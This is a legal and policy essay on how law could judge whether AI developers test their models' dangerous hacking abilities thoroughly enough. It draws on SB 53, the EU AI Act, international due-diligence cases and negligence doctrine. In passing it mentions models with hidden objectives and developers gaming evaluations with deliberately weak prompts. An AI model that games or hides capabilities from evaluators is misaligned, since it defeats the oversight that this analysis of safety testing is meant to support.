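Suppose one developer promises to give its model ten attempts per task but gives it nine, while another promises "appropriate elicitation" and gives its model one. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, the first developer will record about 77 completed tasks out of 100 and the second about 15. The first ran by far the better test, yet it has broken its framework and the second may not have. Holding developers to what they promised therefore gives them a reason to remove specific numbers from later versions of their frameworks.

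Nike's reaction to the *Kasky* ruling suggests that the worry is realistic. The company withheld its next corporate responsibility report because of the legal risk, and did not publish another until 2005. AI developers have also retreated. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. SB 53 may not be the cause, since competition gives them the same incentive. But the retreat undermines the hope that public pressure alone will keep promises strong. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

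SB 53 at least prevents Nike's solution, because a large developer cannot withhold its framework. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty for a framework that leaves out the descriptions the law requires, and a sentence that merely promises "appropriate" testing arguably describes nothing. The ban on misleading statements applies to results, so a vague framework does not allow a company to present 15 successes as a measure of what its model can do. A company that weakens a promise must also justify the change publicly if it is material.

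These replies show that vagueness isn't a complete defence, but they don't establish how much testing is required. A developer could precisely describe a weak method, such as allowing one attempt per task, follow it exactly and report the results with every limitation stated. SB 53 would not penalise that developer, however dangerous its model turned out to be.

Legislators could close part of the gap by regulating the promises themselves, as the EU recently did for environmental advertising. Since 27 September 2026, amendments to the same directive on unfair commercial practices have barred companies from advertising their future environmental performance without clear and verifiable commitments, a detailed plan and regular checks by an independent expert. A comparable rule for AI would let a developer claim to have brought out a model's full abilities only if it published the number of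 attempts, the tools and the computing budget, and let an outsider check them.

The European Code already combines the two approaches. Signatories must write and follow their own framework, but they must also use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, whatever the framework promises. The Code's minimum would then apply to a developer with a weak framework, and a developer that had promised more could also be held to its promise. Developers would still have a modest incentive to promise no more than the minimum. Regulators can reduce that incentive by being lenient when a developer narrowly misses an ambitious promise, which SB 53 permits because its penalties depend on the severity of the violation.

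## The view that diligence must rise with risk and knowledge: international law

International courts expect a state to take more care as the possible harm grows and as science improves. California's SB 53 lets a developer promise to test models with one attempt per task and keep to that promise for years. Under the international approach, one attempt might be enough for a weak model but careless for a strong one, and a test that was good enough in January might no longer be good enough by June.

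Courts developed this view for governments, not companies. In international law, due diligence is a state's duty to do what others can reasonably expect of it to prevent harm, including harm that private companies on its territory cause abroad. The duty goes back to two cases. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in the United States. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

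### Srebrenica and the capacity to influence events

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia sued Serbia, which had supported those forces with money and weapons. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing, although the court did not find that Serbia had ordered the massacre or known for certain that it was coming.

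The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct, so a state must use "all means reasonably available" but does not have to succeed. It breaches the duty if it manifestly fails to take steps within its power that might have helped. How much a state must do depends first on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide, which varies with distance, political and other links, and what the law allows the state to do. No other state had as much influence over the Bosnian Serbs as Serbia did. The duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. Serbia's leaders knew of the hatred in the region, and on 14 July a European Union negotiator told President Milošević in person of his serious concern. The Court did not believe the Serbian authorities' claim that they were powerless.

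By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to exercise a great deal of diligence, because it has the model, the computing power and the engineers, and so has more influence over the testing of its model than anyone else.

In deciding whether Serbia had breached its duty, the Court also refused to consider whether greater effort would have worked, because the failure to try is itself the breach. In California, by contrast, Mildred Valentine lost her implant case partly because nobody could say what longer tests would have revealed. The ICJ did consider whether greater effort would have worked when Bosnia asked for compensation, and it awarded none because nobody had proved that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre.

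One part of the judgment does not fit AI testing well. A state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens, whereas a careless test can breach Article 55 of the EU AI Act even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Court also said it was not setting a general rule for every duty to prevent harm. But it has since applied much of the same reasoning to environmental harm, where it treats the duty to assess a risk as separate from the duty to prevent the harm.

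### A pulp mill on a shared river

Uruguay let a Finnish company, Botnia, build a large pulp mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina sued, alleging pollution and a poor assessment of the project. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators. A state that plans works liable to affect a shared river has not exercised due diligence unless it first assesses their impact. Monitoring must continue once the plant is running, where necessary throughout its life.

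The Court was much less definite about how good the assessment must be. It found that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so each state decides, taking account of the project's size, nature and likely effects. Argentina complained that the mill lacked a third stage of wastewater treatment. Uruguay replied that a third stage was feasible but would use more energy and produce more sludge and carbon emissions. The Court checked the mill against a 2001 European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp, which both governments accepted as the industry standard, and found no evidence that the mill fell short. The mill's discharge of chlorinated pollutants had been more than twice the limit on one day, but the Court wanted evidence of a lasting problem before it would find a breach.

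Uruguay therefore won on pollution but lost on procedure because it had not co-operated with Argentina while planning the mill, as the Court's press release *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) records. In 2015 the ICJ went further in a case about a road that Costa Rica had built along its border with Nicaragua. It found Costa Rica in breach for failing to assess the road's impact beforehand, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm.

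If the same duty applied to AI, releasing a powerful model without testing it would be a breach even if nobody misused the model. But these cases would not help a court much in judging a developer that had tested its model with one attempt per task and recorded 15 successes. The court would need something to compare the test with, and AI has no equivalent of the 2001 document that both sides would accept.

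### Measures that stop being enough

The clearest statement that diligence changes over time comes from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Companies may explore the deep seabed for minerals only if a state sponsors them, and Nauru wanted to know what a sponsor would owe if its company caused damage. A chamber of the tribunal answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that a sponsor must make its "best possible efforts" to ensure that the company obeys the rules, but does not guarantee that it will.

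The chamber called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were once diligent enough may no longer be enough as scientific or technical knowledge advances. The standard also rises with the risk. Looking for minerals is generally less dangerous than detailed exploration, which is less dangerous than mining, so a sponsor must be strictest about mining. A sponsor that ignores plausible signs of danger fails to exercise due diligence, even if the evidence is not conclusive.

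The chamber applied the idea that diligence must rise with knowledge to the seabed rules. The older regulations, for one type of mineral deposit, asked companies only for the best technology available to them. Newer regulations for another type required "best environmental practices". The chamber thought that advances in knowledge explained the change, and that one should normally read the older rules in light of the newer ones. A developer whose framework dates from when single attempts were normal could face a similar argument.

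The chamber accepted that poorer countries might apply precaution differently, but it held that the general duties are the same for all sponsoring countries. It reasoned that otherwise companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries wherever the controls were weakest.

### The climate opinions

In 2024 ITLOS gave a second advisory opinion, at the request of a group of small island states (*Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). The tribunal treated greenhouse gases as marine pollution and said that states owe stringent diligence in controlling them. It expected states with more resources to do more. According to Just Security, it also found that complying with the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, does not necessarily satisfy the law of the sea. Similarly, complying with the Code does not necessarily satisfy the EU AI Act.

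On 23 July 2025, the ICJ gave its opinion, which the United Nations published as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The court agreed that the standard is stringent. It reasoned that the risk to the climate is "indisputably established" and that the best available science shows the risk to be serious and urgent. More generally, the more likely and serious the harm, the more a state must do.

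The ICJ added that states must seek out the scientific information they need to judge a risk. This requirement addresses the concern in *Beshada*, the New Jersey asbestos ruling, that a defence of ignorance rewards industries that do little research. Under the ICJ's approach, a lack of research can itself be a failure of diligence, at least for a state that had the means to do it.

States must also use readily available technology that reduces a risk. Cost may be crucial in deciding what is reasonable, depending on the state's means, and a state that lacks the resources to obtain or act on the science may not be at fault. But limited means do not justify a general exemption, and the duty becomes heavier as a country grows richer. New standards apply to existing activities as well as new ones, a point the Court took from its 1997 judgment on a dam on the Danube.

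### Applying the factors to a developer

The required care therefore depends on how grave and foreseeable the harm is, what the responsible party can do, and what science can currently reveal. All of these factors raise the standard for a leading AI laboratory whose earlier models could already hack, because the possible harm is grave and foreseeable, and extra attempts take few resources and are known to work. Such a laboratory would not be diligent if it stopped after one attempt.

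Capacity also supports the answer that product liability law suggested about secret methods, because a laboratory can use its own methods but not those its rivals hide.

The factors conflict when a small company builds a dangerous model. The gravity of the harm calls for thorough testing, which the company may not be able to afford. The ICJ does not say how to weigh the factors, and concedes that applying the standard can be complex. British safety regulators would ignore the company's finances. That seems the better rule for companies, whether or not it suits states. A start-up that can't afford to test a model properly can decline to release it, whereas a poor country cannot avoid having some kind of climate policy. The seabed chamber's worry about subsidiaries also applies, because if limited finances lowered the standard, a large developer could release its riskiest models through a small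 affiliate.

### Testing again after release

Suppose a developer tests a new model in January with every method then known, and the model completes 30 of the 100 hacking tasks, too few to trigger the developer's strict safeguards. In June, researchers publish a way to divide a long attack among several copies of a model, and this method roughly doubles the scores of similar models.

The January test was diligent, and the June paper does not change that. But the developer has to rerun the test with the new method and, if the model now completes about 60 tasks, add the safeguards. Continuous monitoring, of the kind the ICJ required for the pulp mill, would also mean watching how people use the model, since users may discover a better technique before researchers do.

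None of the courts said how often to check. The seabed chamber's reasoning suggests that the frequency should depend on the risk, so a model that completed 45 tasks in January needs more frequent checks than one that completed 5. A developer would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every new preprint. It could try a promising method on 20 of the tasks and continue only if the score changed.

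Retesting is less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies that other people have downloaded. Under the reasoning in the Srebrenica case, it would still have to use whatever influence it had left, for instance by warning the authorities and likely targets or by changing its next release. The loss of control is also a reason to test such a model more thoroughly before release, while the developer can still withhold it.

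The Code already requires signatories to keep their safety frameworks current. International law adds a reason to do so that does not depend on anyone's promise or on the Code's wording.

### Whether states owe this duty over AI developers

These duties bind states, so a developer cannot breach them. They would affect a developer only through national law, if its government were obliged to require testing. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have an obligation to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible, and on the human right to life, which they read as requiring states to protect people from such threats. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but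 argue that the size of the possible harm is enough to create the obligation as long as the risk is not zero.

Druzin and colleagues go further than the courts by calling precaution a general principle of international law. The seabed chamber saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The ICJ's climate opinion, issued a few months after their article, partly supports them by using precaution as a guide to what diligence requires, but only for environmental harm. Even if they are right, a government could choose whether to meet its duty to regulate through compulsory testing, a licensing system or a ban.

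The Albanian case offers a narrower basis. A state that knows a company's AI agents are breaking into computers abroad, and does nothing, looks rather like a state that knows about mines in its waters. Governments have been reluctant to accept even this narrower duty for computer networks. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts said that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, but listed this as a voluntary norm. A case would also be hard to bring, because neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction.

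The seabed and climate opinions are advisory. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes the ICJ's opinion as authoritative but non-binding guidance. The judgments on Srebrenica and the pulp mill bind only the states that were parties to them.

The climate courts also had settled science, which AI testing lacks. BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* calls the science behind the 2024 opinion "clear and undisputed", and the ICJ could rely on decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up to assess the research. The ICJ derived the stringent standard largely from that certainty. In AI testing, even the number of attempts needed to find a dangerous ability is unsettled. Precaution and the duty to look for information apply even where the science is unsettled, so a court could still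 fault a developer that ignored plausible warnings or never retested. It would have much more trouble faulting one that had followed the research but stopped at ten attempts when its critics wanted fifty.

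## The view that open-ended words must give way to rules or official findings

A developer cannot tell from the words "state of the art" whether ten attempts per task are enough or whether its critics are right to want fifty. On this view, someone must specify what the standard requires before a regulator can fairly punish anyone for failing to meet it. A lawmaker or regulator could set the number of attempts by rule, or a recognised body could periodically announce which methods count as the state of the art. Either way, a developer that allowed only one attempt per task would have known before the test that it was doing too little.

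### When a rule is worth writing

The usual starting point is *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which compares the economic costs of each. Rules tend to cost more to create because a lawmaker must settle their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more later because people must work out what they mean before acting, and a court must work it out again. Writing a speed limit is worth the trouble because millions of drivers will use it, but most of the work of writing a rule would be wasted on a situation that comes up once in a decade.

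Suppose the EU's AI Office must spend €3 million to write a rule setting out how many attempts, which tools and how much time a hacking test needs. Under an open-ended standard such as "state of the art", each developer instead spends €200,000 working this out for every model it releases, and the AI Office investigates one release in ten, at €500,000 per investigation. The standard then costs an average of €250,000 per release, so the rule pays for itself after 12 releases. If testing methods change so quickly that the rule is out of date after ten releases, the standard is cheaper. If the rule lasts for 40 releases, it costs €3 million, compared with €10 million for the standard.

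Frontier testing has few cases compared with road traffic, but a dozen companies that each release several models a year would reach 12 releases within months. The bigger obstacle to rules is therefore how quickly testing methods become outdated. A rule that named a particular piece of scaffolding might be obsolete within a few months, but some methods last longer. Testers have counted successes over repeated attempts for years and will probably continue to do so.

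Developers also know the most about elicitation, which favours a standard, because the AI Office would have to learn what the companies already know before it could write a good rule. But the Office needs much of the same knowledge to judge a company afterwards, so a standard postpones that work and avoids it only for releases that nobody investigates. A company that alone knows what a better test would cost can also exaggerate the figure when a regulator asks why it stopped testing. A rule that requires a fixed number of attempts leaves less room for this.

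Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard whose meaning is settled years later gives little guidance to a company deciding how long to test. Court decisions can fill this gap over time. If a court held that one attempt per task was too few, later developers would have something close to a rule. The AI Office began enforcing Article 55 only in August 2026, so developers do not yet have such decisions.

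A rule does not have to be simple. "Ten attempts per task" would suit some models badly, but a regulator could instead tell testers to keep doubling the number of attempts until a doubling adds fewer than ten completed tasks. The model in the running example has a 15% chance of success per attempt. It would complete about 15 of the 100 tasks with one attempt each, 28 with two, 48 with four, 73 with eight, 93 with 16 and 99 with 32. The testers would stop at 32 because the last doubling added only about six tasks.

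The same rule fails with a weaker model. If the chance of success per attempt is 2%, the model completes about two tasks with one attempt and four with two attempts, so testers following the rule would stop there. With 64 attempts it would have completed about 73. A patient attacker with a modest budget could allow 64, so the testers would certify a dangerous model as weak. A judge applying an open-ended standard could notice this, but under the rule the developer would have a complete defence.

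### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this reasoning to the regulation of advanced AI. They advise lawmakers to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and to add rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. They choose between principles and rules separately for each requirement. For example, duties to report information to the government can already be specific, because it is fairly clear what a government needs to know and companies have reasons to withhold it.

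Their advice on elicitation is unusually cautious. They would keep duties to evaluate models abstract in statutes, regulations, and even voluntary technical standards, which normally supply the detail. Companies have the best engineers and know which techniques work on their own models. The best approach can also differ a lot from one model to the next, so an outsider who wrote a detailed procedure would probably get it wrong.

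In return, Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch closely how companies apply the principles. They think it is much easier to judge whether a company's practice is adequate than to specify it in advance. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Regulators might even station staff permanently in developers' offices.

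They state seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that a regime with more rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong. At least one has weakened since 2024, when they could write that best practices for these evaluations did not exist. Evaluators and government institutes have since published guidance on elicitation. It is far from a complete procedure, but it would support a few minimum rules, such as a ban on relying on single attempts or on results from a model that still refuses the tasks.

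Another assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which Schuett and colleagues admit could support either rules or principles. A company that profits from a low score may interpret a principle in its own favour. It may also satisfy a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and polluted less during them. A developer could likewise give a model exactly the ten attempts a rule requires, but use the worst prompt it had.

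Regulation can also move from specific rules toward broader principles, as American nuclear regulators began to do in the 1990s. By then, their rules had failed to prevent serious accidents such as Three Mile Island, and power companies still found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the comparison with AI is imperfect because the nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did.

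Some later writers want numerical standards sooner. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that risk-based regulation is incomplete without a measurable definition of risk, and proposes statistical tools for checking whether a system stays within preset thresholds. For a hacking test, a regulator might set a maximum success rate and require the developer to prove that its model is below it.

Statistics would not correct for under-elicitation, however. If a model completes 15 of 100 tasks with one attempt each, a standard calculation puts its true success rate on such tasks between about 9% and 23%. That is a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds in one attempt, but not of how often it would succeed for an attacker who allows it ten. A threshold is useful only if the regulator also specifies how hard the testers must try.

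*Position* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether testers can verify what the rules demand. It compares the demands of 21 laws and other governance schemes with what testers can verify by observing a model's behaviour and reading the developer's documents. Singapore's AI Verify scheme does fairly well, because outsiders can rerun its tests and get the same outputs. California's SB 53 is among the four worst cases, on the ground that nobody can verify by these means that a model has no hidden objectives. This may read too much into SB 53, which requires developers to describe their assessments but not to prove the absence of hidden objectives. The limits of verification still matter for rules, because a regulator can easily check that a developer ran ten attempts without learning whether the model has the dangerous ability.

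### Two courts on vague duties

Courts disagree about how vague a legal standard can be. The billing manager at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a data security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against a laboratory. The court assumed that the laboratory's carelessness had been unlawful, but held that an order to make its data security reasonable could not be enforced. Judge Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's new security programme lacked some precaution. The FTC's expert would call the precaution essential, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the order would give the judge no basis for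 choosing between them. If the judge sided with the FTC each time, the court would be managing the company's security through a series of hearings. The FTC responded by writing orders that list specific precautions, such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a much more favourable view of open-ended words in its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar reactor, the source of the German three-level ladder. A farmer living near the site had challenged the first construction permit. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator had taken the precautions necessary under the state of science and technology, and a court in Münster doubted whether parliament could leave so much undecided.

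The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It held that Parliament had to make the fundamental decision on nuclear power itself, and had done so by allowing it under strict conditions. Parliament did not have to write the technical details into the statute. The court reasoned that fixed rules would become outdated and then hold back technical progress and the protection of people's lives and health, while an open-ended reference to science would keep that protection up to date. It also held that the authorities must refuse a permit if the necessary precautions are not yet technically possible. People have to accept only risks so remote that practical reason treats them as ruled out.

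The two rulings can be reconciled, because vague words are less unfair when an official explains them before anyone is punished. The Kalkar operator had to satisfy experts at a licensing authority before the plant could run. If it misjudged what the law required, the authority would refuse the permit or ask for changes. LabMD would have had to decide for itself what was reasonable and then face penalties if it was wrong.

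### Fines under the AI Act

AI testing is like nuclear safety in that the danger is grave and knowledge changes quickly. But the AI Act has no licensing stage for general-purpose models. The developer tests its model, decides for itself whether to release it, and may be fined later, which puts it closer to LabMD's position. The Kalkar reasoning therefore supports using the words "state of the art" in Article 55 more strongly than it supports imposing a large fine under them.

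*LabMD* does not rule out such fines either. The court objected to an order, whereas American judges routinely apply statutes and common-law duties of reasonable care. The closest European equivalent to that order would be a decision in which the Commission told a developer to take corrective measures but asked only for "state-of-the-art elicitation". The developer could fairly reply that it thought it was already doing that. The Commission would be wiser to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the tests to repeat.

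European law allows a fine only if people could foresee what was punishable, with legal advice if necessary. Laws that apply to businesses can meet this requirement fairly easily. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacists. The legal definition of a medicine was vague, but the court expected a professional to take special care and seek advice. The Commission has also fined companies billions of euros under competition law for "abuse" of a dominant position, a phrase no clearer than "state of the art".

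The AI Act gives developers some further protection, since the Commission may fine a provider of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer that allowed one attempt per task could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing this was too few. A developer that allowed ten would have a serious defence if the Commission later preferred fifty, unless someone had told it beforehand that ten was not enough.

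Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks the problem lies deeper in the Act, because its strictest duties depend on "systemic risk", which Carey describes as a stand-in for not knowing what these models might do. Bankers and regulators can learn from past crises how systemic risks develop in finance, but the systemic risks of AI are still mostly speculative. The Act also decides which models pose this risk partly by comparing them with the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances. In Carey's view, the Act builds this uncertainty into its terms instead of resolving it, and leaves companies to decide much of what those terms mean.

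The criticism concerns the concept of risk, not the standard of testing, and Carey still thinks that these models need regulation. But it applies with some force to elicitation, because signatories write the risk scenarios that set the Code's minimum level of it. The Kalkar court accepted open-ended words partly because a public authority would decide what they meant in practice, whereas under the AI Act the company being judged decides first.

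### How the Code's drafters combined rules and standards

The Code was supposed to make the Act more specific. Some of the experts who drafted the Code told the European Parliament's research service that nobody had previously turned legal rules for these models into such detailed guidelines. The service's briefing, EPRS (2025), adds that the work was hard because AI companies, other businesses and civil society groups wanted different solutions.

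Two submissions in the German parliament's lobbying register pushed for more flexible provisions. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* asked for measures that were "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* still found provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and in places stricter than the Act. It warned that they would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit.

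Article 56 of the Act says that codes should include key performance indicators, or measurable targets, where appropriate. The final safety chapter has none. One for elicitation might have set a minimum number of attempts or a computing budget. The result is close to what *From Principles to Rules* advises, which is to leave elicitation open and specify what companies must report. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote that paper, was a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups.

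The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is precise about procedure. A signatory must settle its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least once every 12 months. These deadlines can be checked against a calendar, unlike the requirement that the framework be "state-of-the-art".

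The example of 20 business days for testing falls between a rule and a standard. A company that gave its testers 15 days would not automatically breach the Code, but it would have to explain why. A company that gave them 20 would probably claim it had done enough, so the example may become a maximum in practice. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. In the earlier comparison with launch scores, six engineers spent three weeks (15 business days) on a programming benchmark, for a total of 90 days of work. One engineer who spent 20 business days on the hacking test would satisfy the example with less than a quarter of that work.

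The recitals keep the other requirements flexible. Under them, a provider that achieves equal or better safety by a more efficient method should get credit for advancing the state of the art. Signatories also accept that they should read the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance, so the Office can add detail without reopening the Code.

### A body that declares the state of the art

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed plan for official findings. The memo has 17 authors, including Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, and experts discussed an early version at a workshop in October 2025. Eder and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify as the state of the art, or who should settle competing claims.

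Under the Code's wording, best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond it. Eder and colleagues therefore argue that providers' acceptance cannot establish the state of the art. They say scholars, civil society and independent experts must establish it through scientific debate. Anyone, including a company, may propose an advance, but the evidence must pass checks such as peer review or reproduction by another team.

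A measure would then have to meet three criteria, which the authors base on EU legal precedent:

- Availability means that providers can actually adopt the measure. A method does not always have to be public, and its inventor may disclose only part of it where full disclosure would be dangerous or would stop it from working.
- Proportionality means a good balance between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, precaution justifies a more demanding measure even if it costs more.
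- Verifiability means that outsiders can examine the claim, with documented methods and, for empirical tests, results that others can reproduce.

The university method that raised the running example's score from 15 to 80 would probably qualify once another team had repeated the result on a large model and the AI Office had found the cost reasonable. A laboratory's secret method would not qualify, because nobody outside the laboratory could verify it. It might qualify if the laboratory shared it confidentially with the AI Office and independent testers.

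Proportionality is the hardest criterion to apply. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by one of the organisations behind the memo, places a suitable measure at "the optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". A method is on that frontier if no other method achieves more for the same burden. This rules out wasteful methods, but ten and fifty attempts can both be on the frontier, since fifty reveal more but impose a greater burden. Somebody still has to choose between them, and the precautionary principle favours the higher number but sets no upper limit.

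The people who would have to choose have started to study the problem. Researchers at the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre contributed to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*. According to Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026), the article examines how evaluations can yield useful information about risk without becoming too burdensome. It is academic work, so developers could not rely on it as they could on official guidance.

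Eder and colleagues propose a three-step procedure. Experts first look for gaps in current methods, for instance when a new kind of risk appears. Companies, academics and others then develop ways to fill the gaps and send their evidence to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether a proposed measure meets the criteria and announces the result. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act, would advise the Office on disputed or important claims.

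The Future Society also recommends that the AI Office keep a public register of the measures that currently count as the state of the art, with restricted access to sensitive details. It recommends guidance on how to judge whether a measure works, secure channels for submitting evidence, and regular consultation with leading researchers, government AI institutes and a network of evaluators.

A register would largely answer the objection in *LabMD*. If the register listed repeated attempts in March and a developer tested its model with single attempts in May, the developer could not argue that the law was unclear. An entry would not bind anyone by itself, but signatories have agreed to read the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance, and the Commission could compare a non-signatory's work with a listed method.

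### The Signatory Taskforce and harmonised standards

The AI Office already has a narrower forum, the Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with the companies that signed it. The Future Society describes it as a near-term way to inform providers about the state of the art. The Taskforce can work quickly because only a few companies take part, and they can discuss techniques there that they would not describe in public. But a forum of providers is better suited to establishing what providers accept, which is how the Code defines best practice, a lower standard than the state of the art. If the Taskforce's conclusions became the working definition of the state of the art, that standard would gradually fall to the level of best practice.

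Harmonised standards would carry more legal weight because of the presumption of conformity, but they are slow to produce. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that date and in October 2025 adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. That programme concerns high-risk systems, so a standard on evaluating general-purpose models under Article 55 needs separate work. If the Commission asks for such a standard and does not get an adequate one, it can adopt common specifications itself, which have a similar legal effect.

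The presumption could do harm if a standard on elicitation became outdated. A developer that followed a 2028 procedure in 2030 would keep the presumption until the Commission withdrew or replaced the standard, even if every expert thought the procedure obsolete. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests a safer use for standards. Its scheme leaves much of the technical substance to the provider's documented argument that its system is safe, but requires the provider to specify in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. A standard could similarly require a developer to retest whenever a new technique raised scores on a sample of tasks by a stated amount, without specifying the technique.

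### Delay, capture and dangerous methods

The EU has long used official findings in pollution control. Working groups of officials, companies and environmental organisations, coordinated by the Joint Research Centre in Seville, identify the best available techniques for each industry. The 2001 document that the International Court of Justice used in the pulp mill case came from this process. The EU published its replacement in 2014, and existing mills had about four years to adapt. That schedule suits pulp-making, but methods for eliciting AI capabilities change too quickly for it. A register that the AI Office could amend within weeks would be much better than a standard, though it would need staff who follow the research full time.

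Faster decisions leave less time for outsiders to object, which makes capture by industry more likely. Developers have the most evidence and the most money to spend on submitting it. Schuett and colleagues warn that industry can dominate standards bodies, and would leave more of the work to the regulator where that happens. Involving independent experts helps, but many need developers' permission to test the models. Some evaluators also sell testing services and would profit if the register listed their methods. The AI Office could require contributors to declare such interests and refuse to count a result until a team with no stake in it had reproduced it.

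A register might also encourage companies to do only what it lists. Under an open-ended standard, a developer that knows of a better method has to worry that a court will expect it to use that method. Once the AI Office has published a register, the developer can cite it to defend using only the listed methods. The AI Office could limit this effect by stating that each entry is a minimum and that a company must still use any better method it has.

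The greatest difficulty, which a public document on cleaner pulp-making does not raise, is that a detailed description of how to make a model complete 80 hacking tasks instead of 15 helps criminals as well as other developers. The danger is worst for models whose weights anyone can download. Restricting access would keep the details from most attackers, but it would also prevent the public from checking whether the AI Office had set the level too low. The Commission also could not fairly fine a small developer for ignoring an entry the developer was not allowed to read.

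The AI Office could publish the required result and keep the method confidential. Outside bodies already check medical laboratories in a similar way, by having them analyse samples whose contents the outside body knows. The AI Office could give each developer's testers the same older model and set of tasks, and announce the score that a competent team should reach. Testers who scored 15 when others scored 80 would learn that their technique was poor, without anyone publishing a better one. The comparison would be imperfect because, as Schuett and colleagues observe, the techniques that work best on one model may not work best on another. It would also measure a team's skill but not the effort the team later put into the real test, so the AI Office would still need the records of that test.

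## Which date counts when a past test is judged

A test that looked thorough when a developer ran it can look careless by the time a court examines it. Suppose the developer that recorded 15 successes tested its model in January and released it in March. A criminal used the model to attack a hospital in September, and the case comes to trial two years later, when any competent tester would get 80 successes. If the university group published its better method in the November before the test, the developer had a chance to use it in January. If the group published in February, the developer could still have repeated the test with the new method before release. If the group published in October, the method came too late to prevent the attack.

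Negligence law judges people by what a careful person would have known when they acted. The new European product liability directive is stricter because it also counts what scientists learn while the manufacturer still controls the product. Under both rules, a court has to work out years later what testers could have known in a particular month.

### An accident in 1947, judged in 1954

On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be disastrous and had checked each ampoule, but he did not know that invisible cracks were possible.

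In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal judged the anaesthetist and the hospital by what was known in 1947, and cleared both. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A textbook had warned against storing ampoules in phenol in 1951, and Denning thought a hospital that continued the practice after that could be found negligent.

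In 1947 some hospitals already took the simple precaution of dyeing the phenol a deep colour, which would have shown up in a contaminated ampoule. American publications had mentioned colouring it, and Lord Justice Somervell observed that Dr Graham would only have had to say a sentence to a nurse to have it done. But Dr Graham had never heard of deep dyeing as a precaution, and the only British paper anyone could trace on storing ampoules in disinfectant did not mention it.

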